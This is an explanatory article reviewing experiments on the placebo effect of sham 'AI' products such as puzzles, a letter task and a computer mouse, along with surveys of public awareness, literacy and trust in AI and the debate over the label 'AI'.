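Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people 45 seconds to unscramble the letters of a word such as "radio". They recruited 369 people online for the first experiment. They told one group that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty of the puzzles. They told another that the puzzles would get easier after wrong answers and harder after right ones. They told the rest that the difficulty would not adapt, but everyone got the same 20 puzzles.

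Kosch and colleagues analysed the results of 255 people, after excluding those who had misunderstood the instructions or solved hardly any puzzles. People with the error-based system expected to do significantly better than those with no help, and they still rated their performance higher afterwards. The researchers count this system as AI, but the system they described to participants followed a simple rule. The more sophisticated webcam AI did not clearly raise expectations. People solved 71% of the puzzles with the error-based system, 68% with the webcam AI and 71% with no help, differences small enough to be due to chance.

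For the second experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. Each person did 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly on and 40 with no help. This time people clearly expected to do better with the AI, predicting on average that they would solve 24.4 of the 40 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24.5 and 24.3. Their average prediction was therefore more accurate with the sham AI, because they underestimated themselves without it. Afterwards they still thought they had done better with the AI, although they rated their performance in both conditions lower than they had predicted.

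People who expected more also tended to solve more. The correlation in the first experiment was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This doesn't show that high expectations improve performance, because someone who does crosswords every day has good reason to expect a high score and will probably get one with or without a sham AI.

In the second experiment, Kosch and colleagues compared each person's two scores, which removes differences in general skill. People who expected more from the AI tended to improve more with it (a correlation of 0.28). But people made their second prediction after finishing the first set of puzzles, so anyone who felt they were improving could correctly predict a better score. The average scores hardly changed, and they are better evidence of the description's effect.

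### A sham AI with a bad reputation

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) used a much faster task. A letter, such as E or F, appeared on a screen for a twentieth of a second before a tangle of lines covered it, and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters they had seen. They did this 200 times with an AI supposedly on and 200 times with it off. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let the AI measure their stress and adapt the pace.

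About half the participants heard that the AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The others heard that it was unreliable and had made people perform worse and feel more stressed. Kloft and colleagues thought the negative description would lower expectations, but both groups expected the AI to help. Across estimates made before and after the task, participants put their scores at 142 correct letters with the AI and 130 without it.

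Their actual performance changed far less. They took 604 milliseconds to answer with the sham AI on and 611 with it off, and got 90.07% right instead of 89.35%, or one or two more letters out of 200. Practice made a bigger difference to their speed, as they were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Readers of Aalto University's press release, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, could easily imagine a bigger gain.

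Kloft and colleagues also fitted a model of decision-making in which people gather noisy evidence for one answer or the other until they reach a threshold. In this model, people with the sham AI gathered evidence faster and waited for slightly more of it before answering. That would explain why they became both quicker and more accurate, even though people who hurry usually make more mistakes.

The evidence for even this small gain is weaker than it looks. The effect size for speed was 0.12, based on each person's difference between the two conditions. With 58 people in this part of the analysis, chance would typically shift the average difference by about 8 milliseconds, more than the 7 Kloft and colleagues found. Their statistical model still detected the effect because it used more than 22,000 separate answers. The model accounted for differences in people's overall speed, but not in how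 much the sham AI affected them.

It is also unclear how many participants believed in the AI. After the researchers revealed the deception, only 27 of 64 said they had fully believed in the AI, though some may have been unwilling to admit they had been fooled. The difference in speed did not depend on their answers, so if those answers were honest, belief is a poor explanation for the gain.

An online follow-up with 90 people measured only expectations. Participants who had to prove they had understood the negative description expected less from the AI than those who did not have to, but they still expected to be somewhat faster with it. Part of the optimism in the first experiment may therefore have come from careless reading.

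### A computer mouse labelled "AI"

Some companies sell "AI" computer mice whose only AI feature is a button that opens a chatbot. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (May 2026), researchers mainly from the University of St. Gallen tested what happens when people believe AI is controlling the cursor. They measured performance with Fitts' law, which researchers have long used to compare pointing devices.

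#### Fitts' law

The psychologist Paul Fitts showed in 1954 that the time people need to reach a target depends on its distance and its size. A common version of the law measures the difficulty of a movement in bits:

difficulty = log2(D / W + 1)

D is the distance to the target and W is its width. The movement time then rises in a straight line with the difficulty:

time = a + b x difficulty

Researchers find a and b by fitting the line to measured times. For a target 30 pixels wide and 450 pixels away, D / W + 1 is 16. Since 16 is 2 multiplied by itself four times, the difficulty is 4 bits. For the ordinary mouse in this study, a was -0.023 seconds and b was 0.1998, so the predicted time is about 0.776 seconds. (The article's text gives an older formula, log2(2D / W), but most of the difficulties it lists fit the version used here.)

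Throughput is the difficulty divided by the time, in this case 4 / 0.776, or about 5.2 bits per second. The researchers used a corrected difficulty that also accounts for how widely people's clicks were scattered. A mouse that really helped people point should increase throughput, reduce missed clicks, or both.

#### One mouse with three descriptions

Twenty-eight students used the same wired office mouse, with the same settings, under three descriptions. In one, it was an ordinary mouse. In another, "predictive AI" supposedly corrected jerky movements and sped up long ones, and the researchers staged a small set-up error to make this more convincing. In the "biosensor" version, participants rested their left hand on a sensor that measured nothing. The researchers told them it measured their heart rate, blood oxygen and sweat so that machine learning could adjust the cursor.

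Participants went through the descriptions in varying order and made 225 clicks under each one, on targets of 15 levels of difficulty.

| Average result | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor" AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is easier) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
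| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Both AI descriptions raised expected performance by about two points on a seven-point scale. Workload, usability and measured performance did not differ reliably. The closest to a reliable difference was a drop in usability for the biosensor version, which was significant in one test but not in another that suited the data better. Having to keep one hand on a sensor while using the mouse could easily explain such a drop.

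The interviews gave a different impression from the questionnaires. Most participants said they had noticed the AI's support and generally liked it. They called the "predictive AI" mouse "smoother" and "faster", and one was pleased that it needed smaller hand movements. A few thought it sometimes made them overshoot the target. Nobody suspected that the AI was fake, even when the interviewers asked about deception.

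The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "AI". Anyone told that a mouse corrects jerky movements has reason to expect better results, whether the seller calls this "AI" or "motion smoothing". The promise of help may have mattered more than the label, as it may have with the error-based puzzles. Also testing a mouse labelled "motion smoothing" would have helped to separate the two effects.

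### Why the results on performance differ

Kloft and colleagues reported a gain in performance, while the researchers in the puzzle and mouse experiments did not. The differences in the mouse experiment were nevertheless similar in size to Kloft and colleagues' gain. For the 4-bit target, the fitted lines give times of 0.776 seconds with the ordinary mouse, 0.768 with the "predictive AI" and 0.764 with the "biosensor" version. The times with a sham AI are 1% to 2% shorter, and the gain in Kloft and colleagues' letter task was about 1%. The mouse researchers could not distinguish differences of this size from chance, but Kloft and colleagues concluded that theirs was real.

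The mouse study's 28 participants are too few to show who is right. The researchers chose that number to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.12, they would need roughly 550 people, each using the mouse with and without the label. The study is therefore good evidence that the label doesn't make people much better with a mouse, but it can't rule out a gain of 1%, which few buyers would care about.

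The tasks also differ in how much extra effort can help. Concentrating harder may speed up the response to a flashing letter, but it won't help much with an unfamiliar word. Kosch and colleagues scored their puzzles only as right or wrong, so they would have missed a slight increase in speed.

In the letter and mouse experiments, all the participants knew when the AI was supposedly off. They may have tried less hard then, which would make the sham AI look helpful by comparison. This remains possible because neither experiment included a group that was never told about an AI.

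Changing attitudes to AI are a less likely explanation. Kosch and colleagues published their experiments before ChatGPT appeared, and people today might find a webcam AI more believable. But in a much more recent study, the mouse users had high expectations and still performed about the same, which suggests that higher expectations alone do not produce better scores.

The effects reported in some early studies of sham technology may also have been too large. One experiment found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings that did nothing. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reported a much smaller effect.

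### Customer reviews

If the maker of a fake "AI" mouse had asked these 28 students for reviews, many would have sincerely praised it for help it never gave. Shop reviews also lack a comparison group of owners who used the same product without the label, because nearly every reviewer has seen it.

People can also be quite confident about differences that don't exist. Wu, Dorfler and colleagues (2024), in *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects*, had 30 experienced hearing-aid users wear the same devices, with the same settings, for two periods of three weeks. The participants believed that the settings for one period came from a long series of tests and those for the other from a five-minute procedure. Their average questionnaire scores did not differ significantly between the two periods. Yet 22 of the 30 had a preference, 14 for the long set-up and eight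 for the short one, and gave reasons such as clearer sound. They rated their certainty at about 7 out of 10.

Reviews can expose obvious failures, such as a telephone agent that can't place calls, but they are a poor check on a claim that a mouse moves more smoothly.

Estimates of time saved can be wrong even when the AI is real. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 1,001 American adults did tasks alone or with a chatbot while a hidden timer recorded how long they took. Other people who predicted the results overestimated the benefits of AI on simple tasks. A seller who must show that an AI feature saves time therefore needs to measure the time saved rather than rely on testimonials.

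### Product trials

A trial can separate the effect of a program from the effect of its label by varying both. In a hypothetical example, 400 people rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they feel in front of a fan. Half get a fan controlled by a trained model, and half get one controlled by a fixed rule. The experimenters tell 100 randomly chosen people in each half that theirs is an "AI fan".

| What controls the fan | Described as an "AI fan" | Described as a fan |
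|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Fixed rule | 7.0 | 6.5 |

A simpler trial would compare a trained model described as AI with a fixed rule described as an ordinary fan. It would find a gain of 0.6 points, of which only 0.1 comes from the model and 0.5 from the description.

Sham controls have been rare in research on computer interfaces. Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and found only four studies that compared a working system with a sham. Medical researchers use such controls more often. *Is There Incremental Benefit with Incremental Hearing Device Technology for Adults* describes a trial in which some people unknowingly wore placebo hearing aids. Some of their results improved, but people with real hearing aids improved considerably more, so a product can benefit from a placebo effect and still work.

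Belief can also affect the results of objective tests. In *Placebo effects in hearing aid trials are reliable*, 16 hearing-aid users took a test of how well they understood speech in noise. They scored 70.9% with a device that the researchers called "new" and 66.8% with an acoustically identical one that they called "conventional". Such scores depend partly on how hard the listener tries. A meter that measures a fan's electricity use at fixed settings avoids this problem because the owner's beliefs can't affect the reading.

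### Months of ownership

The 225 clicks with each version of the mouse took a few minutes and the longer word-puzzle experiment about 40, whereas someone who buys an "AI" fan may use it all summer. Over that time the novelty may wear off, or the owner may notice that the fan always changes speed at 26 degrees. Belief in the AI could also grow, for example if owners credit it with improvements that come from their own practice.

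The nearest long-term evidence again comes from hearing aids. In *Impact of digital Labeling on outcome measures*, Bentler, Niebuhr and colleagues (2003) told people they would wear a "digital" hearing aid for one month and a "conventional" one for another. All the devices were digital, and one group unknowingly wore the same device for both months. According to Wu and colleagues, participants reported better results in daily life with the "digital" label (an effect size of about 0.4), but speech tests showed no placebo effect. A technical label can therefore affect people's opinions of a product for at least a month. However, these participants had not chosen the device in a shop, and a buyer who paid extra for "AI" might be more loyal to the product or more easily disappointed.

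Experience doesn't always correct a false belief, because beliefs affect what people try. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. Similarly, an owner who trusts a fan's "AI mode" may never use the ordinary mode long enough to compare the two.

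A sham can also change behaviour without improving performance. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, told 30 people that a device was playing inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking during a card game. The more people expected from the device, the more risks they took. According to *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, an account of the study by the Finnish research institute HIIT, most participants thought the device had helped them. The researchers had rigged the game so that people almost never turned over a losing card, which gave them little chance to find out that the device did nothing. The owner of a smoke alarm with a fake "AI" detector would likewise have little chance to find out before a fire.

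## What surveys show about public knowledge and trust

Buyers could spot some false AI labels on their own if they knew which jobs need AI. Pollsters' questions about AI measure four different things: whether people have heard of it, recognise it in products, understand how it works, and trust it. The answers can differ a lot even for one person. Someone may use a chatbot every day with no idea how it produces a sentence, and an engineer who builds neural networks may distrust the companies that sell them. Most of the detailed surveys are American, and attitudes elsewhere are often quite different.

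### Having heard of AI

In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, surveyed 11,004 US adults. Of these, 26% said they had heard or read a lot about AI, 59% a little and 15% nothing at all.

*Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) compared these answers with scores on a six-question quiz. People who had heard a lot about AI got 4.7 questions right on average, compared with 3.8 for those who had heard a little and 1.4 for those who had heard nothing. Yet only 47% of the people who had heard a lot got all six right.

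Far more people have heard of AI since then. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, describes awareness as rising but uneven, because many people are now knowingly using AI tools for the first time. As more people hear of AI, asking whether they have heard of it becomes less useful for finding out what they know.

### Recognising AI in everyday products

Each question in Pew's quiz listed four things and asked which one uses AI. People could also answer "not sure".

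| Subject | Answer that Pew counted as AI | Chose it | Most popular wrong answer | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health products | A fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep | 68% | A pulse oximeter (4%) | 22% |
| Customer service | A chatbot that answers questions immediately | 65% | An online customer survey (8%) | 20% |
| Online shopping | Recommendations based on earlier purchases | 64% | Stored account details (7%) | 20% |
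| Home devices | A camera that sends an alert about an unrecognised person | 62% | A thermostat programmed to change at set times (8%) | 21% |
| Music | A playlist recommendation | 57% | A Bluetooth connection to speakers (9%) | 21% |
| E-mail | Sorting messages as spam | 51% | Scheduling a message to go out later (13%) | 27% |

Overall, 30% of people got all six right and 31% got two or fewer. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% had a perfect score, compared with 14% of those who had not gone beyond high school.

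Some of the right answers were guesses. On the spam question, 22% of people chose one of the three wrong answers. If they were guessing at random among the four options, about another 7% guessed correctly, so roughly 44% would have known the answer, rather than the 51% who chose it. The quiz was also fairly easy. Kennedy and colleagues found that it was best at distinguishing between people with slightly below-average knowledge and worst at the top of the scale, so a perfect score doesn't indicate expertise.

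The home devices question is the most relevant to the debate about false labels, because one of its wrong answers, a programmed thermostat, is ordinary automation. Just 8% of people chose the thermostat, but they could choose only one answer. Someone who believed that both the camera and the thermostat used AI would probably have chosen the camera, which Pew counted as correct. The quiz therefore can't show how many people would believe a seller who called the thermostat "AI".

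Pew Research Center's national results date from December 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot. *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*, the online version of the survey, still compared visitors' scores with those results in August 2026, which suggests that Pew had no newer national results.

In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about a third of Americans said they had a smart speaker, and smaller shares said they had a doorbell or thermostat with AI features. The doorbell and thermostat figures depend on what owners believe as well as what they own. Owners might count a thermostat that follows a fixed schedule because its box was labeled "AI", or leave out one that contains a trained model because its box was labeled "Auto".

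### Using AI without knowing it

Working with Telescope, an organisation that invests in AI, the polling company Gallup surveyed 3,975 US adults in late 2024. Gallup (2025) reported that only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, although 99% had used at least one of six common products that Gallup considered AI-enabled. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) lists the six as navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media.

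Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they’re using AI* (2025) misreported one of these numbers, giving 64% as the share who said they had used AI when it was the share who had not.

Jones (2025) reports in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* that most people recognised that assistants such as Siri and Alexa use AI, but fewer recognised it in weather apps, maps and streaming services. People may be looking for something that behaves like a person, such as an assistant that answers in a human voice. That would also explain why so many missed the spam filter in Pew's quiz.

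Gallup's conclusion that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without knowing it depends on how Gallup defined AI. According to Tech Brew, the survey's definition was "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". A driver could reasonably say that finding the shortest route no longer "normally" requires human intelligence, since software has done it for decades. Weather apps are even more doubtful examples of AI, because forecasters have long relied on computer simulations of the atmosphere based on the laws of physics, and an app can display the results without using any AI itself. Under Gallup's method, a person who checked such an app and said she had not used AI would count as unaware.

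Ellyn Maese, a researcher at Gallup, told Axios that people are confused about what is "just a computer program" and what is truly AI. Part of that confusion is a disagreement about what "AI" means, which engineers and lawmakers haven't settled either. Pew's quiz has a milder version of this problem. Pew told people beforehand that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", but a customer service chatbot that follows a written menu doesn't learn, and neither does a shop's recommendation system that suggests batteries to everyone who buys a torch.

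Gallup measured only one kind of mistake, failing to notice AI in a product that has it. A false label causes the opposite mistake, in which people see AI where there is none. A survey could measure both by asking about each product separately and including some without AI. In an invented example, Anna and Ben judge ten products, five with a trained model and five that follow fixed rules. Anna says all ten use AI. Ben picks four of the five that do and one of the five that don't. If researchers counted only the AI products that people recognised, Anna would score five and Ben four. If they also subtracted false alarms, Anna would score zero and Ben three, which better reflects how well each could judge a label in a shop.

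### Explaining how AI works

People can recognise a spam filter as AI without knowing how one works. In a nationally representative British survey published in 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked people to explain AI in their own words. They judged that 42% gave a plausible definition, while 25% thought AI meant robots. People who think of AI as robots might not suspect that their mail filter uses it, but they might also doubt that a fan does.

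In May 2023, Pew gave 5,101 US adults a technology quiz that included chatbots. The median score was five out of nine, and only 4% of people got everything right, according to *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (2023), Brewminate's reprint of Pew's report. Far more people knew that Elon Musk ran Tesla and Twitter than understood the technology behind ChatGPT.

This result is more than three years old, and many people have used chatbots a great deal since. But using a system doesn't necessarily teach people how it works, and many drivers don't understand how a car engine works. A chatbot's fluent answers could even mislead its users, because nothing in them shows that the model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token.

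Students who choose to study machine learning can have similar misconceptions. Instructors told Sulmont, Patitsas and Cooperstock (2019) in interviews that students readily attribute human qualities to the technology.

Neither the British definitions nor Pew's quiz tested whether people can tell deep learning from other software. Most shoppers don't need to make that distinction. It would be more useful to know whether they understand that a program can follow rules written by a person or patterns learned from data, since European law draws roughly that line.

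### People who know less about AI are often keener to use it

People tend to expect those who understand AI to be the most eager to use it. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel asked 36 executives at a large European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose those who knew more about AI. In four other groups, 64% to 74% of people predicted that knowing more about AI would make people want to use it more.

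In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy tend to be more inclined to use AI. By AI literacy they mean what people actually know about AI, including technical ideas, good practice and regulation, rather than what they claim to know. They varied their measures of both literacy and receptivity over seven studies so that the result would not depend on one questionnaire.

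| Study | How they measured literacy | How they measured receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (27 countries) | An index of AI education, skills and jobs in each country | Readiness to adopt AI |
| 2 (undergraduates) | 25 questions that the researchers wrote | Willingness to use AI for assignments |
| 3 | 17 questions that Claude and ChatGPT wrote | Reported use of AI over six months |
| 4 and 6 | The 25 questions | Preference for AI or a person across various tasks |
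| 5 | The 17 questions | Readiness to adopt AI |
| 7 | The 17 questions | Preference for AI or a person, for tasks that seemed to need human traits or did not |

People with lower literacy were generally more receptive. In the third study, this held after the researchers accounted for general knowledge and readiness to adopt new technology.

#### AI as magic

The proposed explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Suppose an AI predicts how funny people will find a joke. Someone who knows little about AI may think it must have a sense of humour and feel awe. Someone who knows more sees a program that has matched patterns in many earlier jokes and ratings, which is less exciting. Tully and colleagues compare this to learning how a magic trick works.

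Less knowledgeable people were more eager to use AI, even though they tended to rate it as less capable and less ethical than others did, and feared it more. A person can therefore be keen to use AI and still have a low opinion of it, which is one reason to measure interest and trust separately.

The link also depends on the task. It reversed in the seventh study when the tasks did not seem to need distinctly human traits, and people who knew more about AI were more receptive. Tully and colleagues list sensing temperature among the abilities that people don't regard as distinctly human. If their explanation is right, an "AI fan" should not seem particularly magical to anyone, and its maker should not expect ignorance to help sales much. Ignorance would be more likely to help sell a toy that chats with children.

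These studies measured how much people knew but did not change it, so some other difference between more and less knowledgeable people could explain the results. In the study of 27 countries, the index is also a poor measure of what ordinary people know, and a country with many AI specialists can have a wary public for many reasons, such as high wages that people fear losing. The evidence that AI seems magical comes from a mediation analysis, which has the same limits as the one about emotional trust in the television experiments.

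#### A conflict with Pew's results

Pew's quiz results, by contrast, suggest that people who know more about AI are more enthusiastic about it. Among respondents who got all six questions right, 21% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 12% of those who got two or fewer right. Of the high scorers, 44% also said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12% of the low scorers.

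The difference in reported use is probably less informative than it looks. People can only report the AI they recognise, so those who know that spam filters and playlists use it will report more of it. Pew asked how people felt about AI's spread through daily life, while most of Tully and colleagues' studies asked whether people would use AI themselves or prefer it to a person. Tully and colleagues' finding that knowledgeable people fear AI less and rate it as more capable fits Pew's result quite well. The two groups also tested different kinds of knowledge. Someone can know that a fitness tracker uses AI without knowing what training data is.

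People who know more about AI seem to have a better opinion of it but, for many tasks, to be less willing to use it. A seller who presents AI as mysterious may attract customers who are later disappointed. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary of the research for marketers, warns that stressing the "magic" of AI may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do.

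### Trust and concern

Questions about trust are the most common and probably the hardest to interpret, because small changes in wording can shift the answers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) therefore compares five recent American surveys that asked about AI in different ways.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
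| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% positive |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expected more harm, 34% more good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More negative than positive |
| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

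The share of positive answers ranges from 9% to 34%, largely because the surveys offered different options. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. In Quinnipiac's survey, only 11% chose neither good nor harm. A newspaper could therefore report that about a tenth or about a third of Americans have a positive view of AI, and cite a sound survey for either figure. Negative views outnumber positive ones in all five surveys, despite the differences in wording.

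Roser included only surveys based on probability samples, in which pollsters choose people at random instead of letting anyone sign up, because volunteers for online polls can be very different from the public. Random samples are still imperfect, since most people decline to take part. Pew's 2022 survey had a cumulative response rate of 4%, counting refusals at every stage of recruiting the panel. Pollsters adjust the results to match the population in age, education and other traits, but they can't easily correct for people who refuse online surveys because they dislike technology.

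Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the share jumped from 38% to 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. A change in the question's wording can't explain the jump. Pew replaced "artificial intelligence computer programs" with "artificial intelligence (AI)" in 2022, and that year's result was almost the same as 2021's.

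#### The pace of development

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 whether AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said "too fast" and 8% said "too slow". Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say "too fast".

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports on a similar question asked in February, which, unlike the AP-NORC poll, let people answer "not sure". While 16% chose that option, the share answering "too quickly" was almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, at 63%. Fewer people said the pace was about right (19% instead of 27%) or too slow (2% instead of 8%). The surveys were seven months apart, but the comparison suggests that most people who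 say AI is moving too fast hold that view firmly enough not to choose "not sure".

The question is about the technology's pace, though, not trust in any product. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast presumably believes that it works, or will soon. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who believed that most "AI" was just sensors and timers would have little reason to fear this.

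#### Other countries

Americans are unusual in how they feel about AI. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey in 32 countries, found almost equal amounts of excitement and nervousness, often in the same people. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about products and services that use AI, and those in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. This pattern fits Tully and colleagues' comparison of countries, but that comparison also used Ipsos data, so the two findings are not independent. Ipsos recruits from online panels, and in countries such as India and Brazil its participants tend to be more urban and better educated than the population,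 so some of the enthusiasm there may be specific to city dwellers with good internet connections.

### Are false labels a reason for distrust?

In these surveys, people mostly distrust AI for reasons other than AI washing. Critics of AI washing often argue that false claims will damage trust in AI as a whole. This is plausible, because a buyer who finds that her "AI" fan follows one rule may doubt the next AI claim she reads.

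Jobs come up most often. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten people in the Gallup and Bentley University survey expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, while only 6% expected it to increase them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed participants in the AP-NORC poll for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A truck driver in Minnesota imagined driverless trucks running along his motorway day and night, and a teacher in Utah was angry about the lack of regulation.

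Safety is another concern. About eight in ten adults in the same poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pew found in February that most Americans expected AI to put their personal information at risk, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports worries about AI in politics and the military. These worries are all about what real AI will do.

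People's views of AI also vary with their personal experience of it. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll in which 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. The figure was 62% among people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. Using AI may make people less worried, or worried people may avoid it.

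Two results come closer to measuring whether people think sellers are honest. In the Gallup and Bentley survey, only 27% of people trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, though "responsibly" could refer to layoffs or privacy as well as truthful advertising. Across Ipsos's 32 countries, 46% of people said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers. This shows that commercial motives can reduce trust, but the question was about a working AI that gives biased advice, and it asked people to predict their own reaction.

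None of these figures links distrust to false labels, but a link is still possible, because people answering a question about jobs or speed have no opportunity to mention a disappointing AI toothbrush. Pollsters could ask people who distrust AI to explain why in their own words, then count how many mention products with exaggerated AI claims. They could also run a survey experiment in which a random half of the participants read about a fan with a false AI label before everyone rates their trust in AI, fans and appliance makers. If only trust in appliance makers fell, that would mean people blame the seller and not the technology.

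Americans' concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023. Ipsos found that attitudes around the world also shifted suddenly between those years, then changed little. ChatGPT became popular in that period, sellers had more reason to put "AI" on their products, and news about jobs and dangers increased. Any of these could have caused the jump.

### Do people overrate or underrate AI?

To find out whether people overrate an AI system, researchers have to compare how well people expect it to do a particular task with its actual performance. A general opinion of AI can't be used for this because it can't be right or wrong in the way that an estimate can.

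In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in chatbot answers with the accuracy of those answers. Participants saw a language model's answers to factual questions, with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They tended to overestimate, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models tested are now several generations old and newer ones make fewer mistakes, so people with the same confidence today might overestimate less. The effect of length may have changed less, because it comes from how people read.

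In research on the "efficiency-gain illusion", people also overestimated how much a chatbot would help with simple tasks. People expected far too much of a mouse with a sham AI, too. But Gallup's respondents often failed to notice AI in maps and streaming services, and Tully and colleagues found that people who know little about AI rate its abilities lower than better-informed people do.

These results are compatible if people judge AI mainly by how visible it is. They may expect too much from a system that talks or carries an "AI" label, and overlook one that sorts their mail in the background. This is a guess, because none of these studies compared visible and invisible systems of equal quality. If it is right, sellers could exploit people's high expectations by falsely labeling a simple product "AI", while a company that runs a trained model behind an "Auto" button would get no credit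 for it.

AI's rapid progress makes it harder to tell whether people overrate or underrate it. Someone who formed an opinion of chatbots in 2023 and kept it may have overrated them then and may underrate them now. Surveys of beliefs about AI's abilities therefore need a date and a named system, but most of the polls on trust ask about "AI" in general.

### Teaching people about AI

In a randomised experiment published in 2022, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin tested whether tutorials could keep people from relying too much on a machine-learning model. Participants made decisions with the model's help, and some received a tutorial first. The important cases were those unlike the model's training data, on which such models often fail. An interactive tutorial about the specific model made participants who were already good at the task less likely to rely too much on the model in these cases. The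 tutorials did not affect how much weaker participants relied on it.

This modest success concerns behaviour rather than understanding. A person may learn to be careful with one model without being able to judge the next. It also suggests that lessons about AI can help shoppers only to a limited extent, because people need some knowledge of a task to notice when a machine is doing it badly.

Changing the information a system gives its users may be easier than teaching them about machine learning. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the researchers reworded the explanations to express doubt when the model's internal confidence was low. Without a course in machine learning, participants then became better at estimating how accurate the answers were and at telling right answers from wrong ones. A label on an appliance could work in a similar way if it stated what the AI does, for example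 "estimates the load with a trained model; all other settings are fixed". Steyvers and colleagues did not test appliances, and a shopper would still have to trust that the maker's description was accurate.

Sellers may not welcome better-informed customers. Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI could make it less appealing, although they did not test this by teaching anyone. A trial could do so by giving a random half of the participants a short lesson on the difference between written rules and trained models. All participants would then judge the ten products from the example with Anna and Ben and say which they would buy. If the lesson reduced both false alarms and interest in the products that really contain AI, honest makers would lose some sales along with dishonest ones.

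## Arguments for dropping, narrowing or keeping the word

Changing the word "AI" in what writers and sellers publish could reach people who never take a lesson on the subject. Critics have proposed versions of this since the 1970s. Some want to drop the word altogether, and others want to use it only with a more exact description. Most sellers keep using it as before. Each position depends on a factual claim about AI or about how people understand the word, and few of these claims have been tested directly.

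### Dropping the word

The oldest argument comes from inside the field. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that his fellow researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He called these names wishful mnemonics. His argument has four steps:

1. A programmer can give any piece of code any name.
2. The name "UNDERSTAND" suggests that the code does something the programmer has yet to demonstrate.
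3. Other people, and above all the programmer, may then take the name as evidence.
4. Programmers should therefore use a meaningless name, such as "G0034", and see whether they can still convince anyone that the code understands.

The same test works on products. If a shop renamed the fan's "Smart AI Mode" as "Mode G0034", all buyers could still learn from the listing is that the speed changes with the room temperature.

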